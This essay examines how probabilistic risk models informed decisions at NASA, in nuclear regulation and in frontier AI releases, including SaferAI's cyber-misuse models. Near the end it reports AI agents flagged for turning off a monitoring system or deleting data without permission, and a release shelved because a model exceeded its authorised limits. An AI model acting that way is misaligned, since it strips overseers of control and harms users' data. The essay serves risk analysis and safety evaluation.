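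The regression supports what Thiokol's engineers had already recommended, so it would have added little to their own judgement. It might have helped them answer managers who said that the record showed no effect of temperature. Nobody can test whether it would have changed those managers' minds, and accurate forecasts did not change doctors' behaviour in the SUPPORT trial. A risk model also cannot correct a decision if its result does not reach the people making it. The commission found that the managers with final authority did not know of the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not know that NASA's booster manager had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, for six flights in a row.

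### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote an appendix to its report about how people at NASA estimated risk. Their estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the lower ones. Feynman observed that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

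Estimates of the risk of a main engine failure varied just as widely. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A model built from any of these groups' estimates could have been wrong by a factor of hundreds, even if its arithmetic was correct.

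The shuttle flew 135 times and two crews died, about 1 flight in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate implies 1.35 expected losses, close to the actual two.

Feynman also criticized a formula that NASA used to predict O-ring erosion. Some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice as high as the curve, so erosion of twice the predicted amount should have surprised nobody. NASA still took false comfort from the prediction and used it as a reason to keep flying, so Challenger is not simply a case of people ignoring models.

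NASA's wider reluctance to calculate accident probabilities went back to the Apollo programme. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." During Apollo, General Electric had estimated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely at less than 5%. NASA then landed crews on six of seven attempts and brought all seven crews home. Managers who remembered that forecast had some reason to distrust the method, though the figures they used instead understated the risk.

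### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had applied probabilistic risk assessment to a whole reactor a decade before Challenger. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study of two plants with different designs.

WASH-1400 used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a certain leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. That path damages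 the core once in 100,000 reactor-years, and adding the frequencies of all such paths gives the total frequency of core damage. WASH-1400 estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team had weak estimates for failures with a shared cause. For the valve and backup in section one, the rate of joint failure could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000, if they fail independently, to 1 in 100, if they always fail together. The team lacked data on most such pairs, so it often took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here 1 in 1,000. This figure is a compromise between two assumptions and is not based on measurement.

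The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and an advance, but that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The group could not tell whether the estimated risks were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with dangers such as meteorites, and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The NRC did not reject event trees and fault trees, or the study's findings about which failures mattered most.

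Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. WASH-1400 found that small leaks, equipment upsets and human error contributed more to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident combined all three. This is good evidence that a model made largely of judgements can add something to expert opinion, because combining them drew attention to accidents the experts had neglected. The finding was public for over three years before the accident but changed few rules in that time.

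The accident at Three Mile Island counts against the estimated frequency of core melts, though a single accident cannot refute it. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only about a 2% chance of a core melt. The study also focused more on operators failing to act than on operators switching off working equipment, as they did at Three Mile Island.

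### Why the regulator did not rely on the numbers alone

Two official investigations of the accident recommended wider use of risk assessment, which began to affect regulatory requirements. Assessments repeatedly identified a complete loss of alternating-current power as a major source of risk, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to show that it could cope with such a blackout for a set time.

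In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. The results would complement its existing rules, many of which are deterministic, meaning that they require a particular protection however unlikely the accident seems. One such rule requires key safety systems to keep working even if any single component fails.

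The NRC's 1999 white paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* distinguishes risk-based from risk-informed decisions. A risk-based decision would rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. A risk-informed decision also considers other factors, such as safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster). The NRC rejected the risk-based approach for reactors because of the uncertainties in the assessments, including whether they cover everything that could go wrong. Even a wide margin of error for the listed accidents does not account for accidents that nobody listed.

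Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, describes how the NRC uses risk estimates when a plant's owner wants to change its equipment or procedures. The NRC will normally consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is below about 1 in 10,000, but it normally won't consider a larger increase. A low estimate isn't enough for approval, because the change must also comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and include monitoring afterwards.

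Comparing the risks of two versions of the same plant is also less demanding than estimating the total risk. If an assessment omits a type of accident that is equally likely in both versions, the difference between them is unaffected. For a similar reason, the comparison between launching Challenger at 31°F and at 60°F was more robust than the risk estimate for either temperature.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. It finds that all five use some mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities, and it recommends the same for AI.

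### Estimated and observed core damage

Modern assessments of American plants commonly estimate one core-damage accident per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors have run for a little under 5,000 reactor-years, with one severe core-damage accident, Three Mile Island. The observed rate is therefore about 1 in 5,000, but with a single event the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, which covers all of those estimates. The rate would double if the count included the 1966 partial meltdown at Fermi 1, a demonstration reactor near Detroit.

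US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without core damage. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate of core damage is probably below 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. Confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take a fleet of 100 reactors about 3,000 years without core damage.

Three such accidents have happened worldwide in around 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 0.1%. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to believe as a worldwide average over the whole period. It could still be right for a particular modern plant, since Chernobyl had a very different design and many plants have improved.

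Fukushima also shows that an estimate can be wrong when it leaves out a cause shared by several failures. One tsunami disabled the power supplies of several reactors, and three cores melted. Most assessments considered one reactor at a time, and many gave little attention to floods and earthquakes. Counting damaged cores instead of accidents would raise the worldwide rate from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 4,000, but the three Fukushima meltdowns are not independent evidence.

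Near misses provide more data. For each serious incident at an American plant, NRC analysts calculate how likely core damage was, given the equipment that had failed. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the NRC later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Such calculations use more of the record, but they cannot fully check event trees and fault trees because they rely on the same kinds of models.

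### Cases chosen with hindsight

People study Challenger and Three Mile Island because they ended badly, so they are poor evidence of how often a warning is right. To judge whether NASA should stop whenever engineers object, an analyst would need a list of every serious objection, including those raised before flights that went well, and the consequences of each delay. Challenger is only one entry on that list, so it can't show whether a model that would have stopped it would also have stopped dozens of safe launches.

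Working after the accident, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also knew which joint had failed and that temperature was the suspected cause. A shuttle has a very large number of parts, and each one's record could be compared with temperature, pressure, age and much else. If 500 such comparisons were made where no real connection existed, about two would still show a pattern as striking as the one in the O-rings, which had a 1 in 250 probability of arising by chance. But the engineers had named the joint and the temperature the evening before the launch, and they had a physical reason, because cold rubber springs back more slowly. Chance is therefore a much less likely explanation than it would be for a pattern first noticed afterwards.

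Assessments completed before an accident are better evidence, and WASH-1400 is one of the few. Another is a study of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return, which the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell began in 1988, as she recounts in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Her analysis with Paul Fischbeck included damage from insulation falling off the fuel tank, and it found that a small share of the tiles accounted for most of the risk. In 2003, a piece of that insulation struck a carbon panel on the leading edge of Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. The tile study did not cover that part of the heat shield.

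## AI risk models built from expert estimates

The Reactor Safety Study had few accidents to draw on, but it could use records of how often valves and pumps failed. Comparable records often don't exist for a new AI system, so experts have to supply many of the numbers needed to estimate its harm. A risk model built from those numbers adds few facts to the experts' judgement, but it could still do the arithmetic more reliably, make them consider each part of the problem, or show where they disagree.

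In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, describe how to build AI risk models from expert estimates. They want to be able to say, for example, that if an AI system scores above a certain level on a test, they are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

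### From a ransomware gang to a yearly loss

The method starts with a scenario made up of an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. In one of the nine scenarios, a gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

The expected yearly damage from such attacks is

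number of gangs × attempts per gang per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The model assumes that the gang must succeed at every stage of an attack, so it calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying together the chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and include getting in, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other machines.

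SaferAI first estimated these factors for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. With 10 gangs each making 200 attempts, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the yearly damage is about $102 million. These figures come from industry surveys, government reports and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them. Even for this baseline, the evidence is limited and inconsistent. One source reported an average ransom payment of about $550,000 and another reported $3.9 million. Two sources reported that about 30% of victims pay, while another implied that more than half do.

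SaferAI then linked the factors to what an AI system can do, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. SaferAI measured an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could complete. Some of the links are weak. For example, the model uses Cybench to estimate how AI affects the chance that a victim pays a ransom, because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark suits that purpose.

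Experts then estimate the uplift, the increase in a person's success at a harmful task from access to an AI system. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a structured elicitation protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. This meant 50 sets of estimates per expert in each round. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and privately revised their numbers. SaferAI estimated that this process costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks for one full scenario, and used it only for the ransomware scenario above.

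Finally, a computer combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible yearly damage.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the nine experts with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario, so readers can compare its estimates with the experts'. The table shows the language model's estimates for gangs with full use of the best AI systems of late 2025.

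| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| Total yearly damage | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Total if AI could do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

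The high estimate of total damage with 2025 systems is about 200 times the low one. The most likely total, $103 million, is not comparable with the $102 million estimated without AI, which is a product of best guesses. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, and that peak can lie far below the distribution's average.

The same effect explains the low chance of success in the table. Multiplying the most likely values for each stage gives about 11%, or 4% if the victim's decision to pay counts as a stage, but the most likely value of the simulated product is 1.6%. An expert who multiplied her best guesses in her head would miss this difference, so the simulation adds something to her judgement.

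A decision based on expected damage depends on the average simulated total, which is heavily influenced by extreme values. In the nine human experts' results, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals. A small share of very high totals therefore accounts for much of the expected damage, and Murray and colleagues concede that people find it hard to judge such extremes intuitively.

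The language model's estimates of the chance of success at each stage were, on average, within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the humans' estimates of the total increase in damage were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The language model's answers also varied less than the experts', but this is weak evidence that they are accurate. One language model played all five invented specialists, so they probably share most of their errors, and the variance formula for a board of similar experts applies to them too.

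In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the models implied that access to late-2025 AI systems would reduce the expected damage. The language model had suggested that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the reduction came from the shape of its estimates. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

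Suppose a factor has a most likely value of 10 without AI and could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Its average is 23.5. If the language model then puts the most likely value with AI at 12, with a range of 5 to 30, the average is 13.8. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by 41% because the new range is narrower. (These figures are invented.)

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, raises a concern about using AI systems in place of human experts to estimate the danger of AI. As these systems become more capable, their answers may become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Agreement with human experts cannot rule out this bias, since the humans may be wrong as well.

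### The missing test against incidents

When SaferAI published its models, it had not compared their results with real incidents, and it advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. Several of its researchers co-wrote the 2026 workshop paper, which also reports no such comparison and describes validation as one of the least developed parts of the field.

The researchers roughly checked the ransomware scenario without AI. The model implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in this line of crime earned as much per head, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the model's figure for a typical gang's income is reasonable. But the number of gangs in the scenario cancels out of the calculation, so the check would not reveal an error in that number. Ransoms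 are also only about a fifth of the damage in the model, and the check does not cover the effect of AI.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the yearly figures. A tenfold rise would probably be visible, but a doubling might not be, because in one survey that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another. The figures also cover only what happened when criminals had access to AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to know how much damage there would have been without it.

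Parts of a model are easier to test than the whole. Researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group complete a task. This would test the estimate of how much AI helps at one stage of an attack, but not the estimates of how many gangs there are or how much damage they do.

### What multiplication does to errors

Dividing a problem into parts can make the final estimate better or worse, depending on how the errors combine. Suppose a total is the product of five factors, and an expert's estimate of each could be too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Errors in a product add on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the product is uncertain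 by a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. If the expert makes the same error in every factor, nothing cancels, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

An estimate of $100 million would mean a range of $21 million to $470 million if the errors are independent, and $3 million to $3.2 billion if they are fully shared. In between, if every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the product is uncertain by a factor of

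2 to the power √(5 + 20r).

This is 8 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 15 at a correlation of 0.5.

Errors are likely to be shared across factors because all the factors depend on the same AI system. An expert who overestimates how much the system helps a gang break into a network will probably also overestimate how much it helps the gang spread inside. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models nevertheless treat their factors as independent. Estimating the correlations would give the experts more work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

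SaferAI's simulation partly addresses the problem. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so if one of the nine is more pessimistic than the others about every factor, that expert's high estimates are combined in the same run and widen the final range. But the simulation can't show whether all nine are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Experts can instead estimate the total directly. If an expert's direct estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10, the five-factor product is less uncertain when the errors in its factors are independent (a factor of 4.7) and more uncertain when their correlation is 0.5 (a factor of 15). The two methods are equally uncertain at a correlation of about 0.3.

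### Ask about the parts, or about the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, and Jakub Kryś of SaferAI debated this choice in 2026 in the comments on a summary of SaferAI's method. Roger guessed that experts would do better if they saw everything known about an AI system and then estimated the median yearly damage. Benchmark scores are a poor summary of what a system can do, and he thought the multiplication contributed far less here than in a nuclear risk assessment. He also thought it left out considerations that could change the answer completely. For example, many more people may attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in.

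Kryś replied that experts had told SaferAI that narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that they agreed on them more easily. An expert who is asked to estimate the total risk has to imagine the whole chain of events, and two experts may imagine different chains without noticing. An explicit structure also shows which factors contribute most to the risk, which helps people decide what to defend. But Kryś accepted that the benchmarks were probably the method's main limitation, and he was not sure whether the advantage of narrow questions remained once the estimates were multiplied together.

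Roger did not consider easier agreement an advantage. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the parts. The organisers' choice of structure then hides that disagreement. He favoured asking experts to explain their totals, with calculations if they liked, so that others could check the reasoning.

His point about omissions is partly right. SaferAI's experts could allow for higher profits when they estimated the number of gangs. But two of the models' assumptions push the estimates up. The models assume that criminals can get past any safeguards on the AI system. They also assume that defenders do not adapt, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. The models leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

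Experiments on breaking estimates into parts support each side under different conditions. In a 1994 study, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities for ten problems, some directly and some by multiplying estimates of the parts. Multiplying was more accurate for extremely large quantities that people were very unsure of, but often less accurate for more familiar ones. The yearly damage from AI-assisted cybercrime is both extremely large and very uncertain, which favours Kryś.

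Splitting a problem into parts helps only if people know more about the parts than about the total. For ransomware without AI, they may know more about the total. Analysts publish yearly totals for ransom payments, but hardly anyone outside the gangs knows how often attempts to gain administrator rights fail. The case for splitting is stronger when estimating the effect of AI, because no total is published and trials can measure how much AI helps attackers at individual stages. A sensible compromise might be to start from the recorded total and ask experts only how much AI would multiply each factor.

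Neither Roger nor Kryś cited a direct comparison of the two approaches on cyber risk, although Kryś thought one would be interesting. Such a comparison would be easy to run for past years. A researcher could ask security experts who have not seen last year's ransom total to estimate it both directly and in parts, then compare the two estimates and their average with the published figure.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

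The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. Before experts estimate the unknown quantities, they answer ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts score well if their ranges are narrow and the true values fall outside them about 10% of the time. Experts with very poor scores get no weight.

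Ten questions can be enough to expose serious overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the true value about one time in ten, so the chance that such an expert would miss five or more of the ten is only about 1 in 600.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies by setting aside some of the known answers. Weighting experts by their scores beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33, on a measure that combines calibration with narrowness. The improvement came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, while calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. That trade-off is doubtful in safety decisions, where a range that wrongly excludes a disaster may do more harm than one that is too wide. The scores would still show which experts are badly overconfident.

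SaferAI weighted all nine experts equally and reported no questions of this kind. Its researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as people who know they are in a minority perhaps should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures how experts respond to disagreement, and Murray and colleagues point out that all nine could be far from the truth. Some answers also seem to have needed more checking. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

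Cooke's questions also have a limit, because an expert who knows how ransomware gangs behaved last year may be no better than other experts at predicting what those gangs will do with an AI system that does not yet exist.

### Networks of causes

Some of the researchers who wrote the workshop paper had earlier proposed a different kind of risk model, a larger Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. SaferAI's models are simple networks that follow one attack from start to finish, while the larger network, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, covers the wider system, including defences. It gives the probability that the threat exceeds a limit chosen in advance, which could trigger an audit or a pause.

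A network can represent a shared cause explicitly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is good at finding software flaws. If it is, a gang has a 90% chance of success at each of two stages, and if not, a 10% chance. Each stage has a 50% chance of success overall, so treating them as independent gives a 25% chance of success at both. The correct figure is 41%. SaferAI's method can also give 41%, because experts estimate the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. But they would have to work out for themselves that this chance is 82% for the second stage, whereas a network would calculate it.

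A network requires more estimates. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor, since it can make a result look more precise than it is.

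The workshop did not settle which structure suits which risk, how to combine different kinds of evidence or who should check the results, but it leaned towards using several risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions rank the same precautions in the same order, that ranking may be enough to choose a precaution, even if their estimates of the damage differ widely. But agreement between models is weaker evidence if the same few experts supplied the numbers for all of them, just as two lines of evidence in a safety case count for less when both rest on the same specification.

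Participants also pointed out that any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways an AI system could do harm, so the sum of their risks is at best a lower bound. If that bound is already above the limit, the system is too dangerous to release, but if it is below, scenarios that nobody modelled could still take the total over the limit.

### Do such probabilities have any basis?

A more basic objection is that for some AI risks there is nothing to base an estimate on. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, which partly works for asteroid impacts because small ones are common and physics connects them to large ones. Neither is possible for extinction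 caused by AI. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster is right. The essay imagines two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the essay predict different events. If they predicted the same events, each would need about 80,000 forecasts by a rough calculation, which is still far more than anyone could collect for rare disasters.

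It applies only in part to the cyber models. Ransomware attacks happen every day, so SaferAI could use past events for its figures on attacks without AI. Its estimates of what AI adds are mostly personal judgement, but they concern changes to a familiar crime, and later figures can contradict them. There is no comparable record of loss of control over an AI system. Kryś said that SaferAI was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to that risk, although the original methodology was meant to cover it too.

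The essay's objection is also mainly about governments, which have to justify the burdens they impose on people who may not share the forecaster's beliefs. The essay accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company that releases an AI system is acting as if the probability of harm were below its limit, even if nobody has written down an estimate. Writing the estimate down lets others challenge it but does not make it more accurate.

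## AI release decisions: where a model can change the verdict

AI developers rarely estimate the probability of serious harm when they release a system. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major release, which reports the tests they ran and their conclusions. The tests produce many numbers, but the conclusions are mostly in words, such as "very low" risk. As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that a release decision depended on a quantitative risk model.

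### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Before releasing a system at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it must have them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. In the framework's 2025 version, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a board committee can review it.

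GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first system OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A system gets that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. No test score corresponds directly to "many" or "well-protected", so someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the definition.

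On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, citing new test results and expert assessments. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

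The experts therefore produced some of the evidence they weighed. A formula that used only the benchmark scores would have had less information than they did.

| Question | What OpenAI measured | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra carry out serious cyberattacks? | Scores on tests, and attacks found in expert-led trials | Whether this meets the definition of Critical |
| Can it help someone make a biological weapon? | Scores on eight laboratory and design tests | Where to set the cut-offs |
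| Will it refuse to help attackers? | It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests | Whether that is enough, given the other safeguards |
| Will it exceed its instructions? | 34 serious warnings in 54,218 simulated tasks | Whether that is rare enough |

The biology assessment comes closest to a fixed rule, but its cut-offs are judgements too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level, with cut-offs based on how well human experts did. Astra passed three, and OpenAI treated it as High. One of those passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a cut-off of 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right. OpenAI used the second figure because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

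Astra passed none of the four tests for the Critical level in biology, so OpenAI did not place it there. For three of these tests, OpenAI set the cut-off after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that the choice was difficult. On the fourth, predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. It would have passed with a cut-off of 0.5. None of the cut-offs corresponds to a stated probability of harm.

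### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier systems

In a 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the system contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every frontier system more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult, subjective judgements about each system's capabilities. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain estimates of capability, because a better estimate cannot change the decision if the company will take the same precaution either way.

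Anthropic has also judged new systems by comparing them with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the system is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged very low, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises similar reasoning about an earlier release. Anthropic had written no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the system did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview. The essay argues that some of the reassurance goes further than the evidence, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

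Comparing two systems is easier than estimating the total risk of either, as it was for two versions of a reactor. But if Anthropic misjudged the earlier system's risk, the error carries over to every later system judged against it. Small increases can also accumulate, since ten releases that each look much like the last but raise the risk by 10% together multiply it by about 2.6.

A release can also take several forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same underlying system with different safeguards, and only Fable is for general use. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A risk model may be more likely to change the conditions of a release than to stop it, because choosing between conditions only requires the model to rank the options correctly.

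Developers sometimes decide against a release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Code asks developers of the most advanced systems to use "state of the art" methods for both risk modelling and risk estimation, but does not define those methods. Under the Code, risk modelling starts from scenarios of how a system could cause harm, and risk estimation then covers how probable and severe that harm would be.

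The Code accepts an estimate expressed as a probability distribution or as a verbal rating such as "moderate". Developers must set measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a system can do, and may add risk estimates to them. A developer can therefore meet these requirements without calculating a probability of harm. The Code also leaves it to developers to propose how much risk is acceptable.

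*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of risk management in other industries. An organisation first sets a limit on the risk it will accept, then estimates the likelihood and consequences of harm, and finally compares that estimate with the limit. A developer without a stated limit cannot make this comparison or apply the gate rule, however good its estimate.

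### The same results again, or new information?

If a developer builds a risk model from only the test results that its experts have already read, the model may use those results more consistently than the experts do, as Goldberg's formulas did. But it has no information about the system that was unavailable to the experts, so its errors will probably resemble theirs.

A statistical model is most likely to help with arithmetic, especially if it includes how many people will use the AI system. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, such as turning off a monitoring system or deleting data without permission. That is a reduction of 53%, with a rough 95% interval of 30% to 69%. Astra's rate was about one flag in 1,600 tasks, which OpenAI calls very low. At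 that rate, a million similar tasks a day would produce about 630 flags. If people gave Astra more than 2.15 times as many tasks as they gave Sol, the total number of flags would rise despite the lower rate.

Records of real use can also improve the estimated rate itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with one system, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next system write the reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After release, they compared the forecasts with the rates the same language model found in the new system's real replies.

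Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even last year's rates would correlate strongly with this year's. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts rates more accurately than assuming they won't change.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming rates would stay the same (p = 0.66), although its forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, but a weighted mixture of the two forecasts might do better than either.

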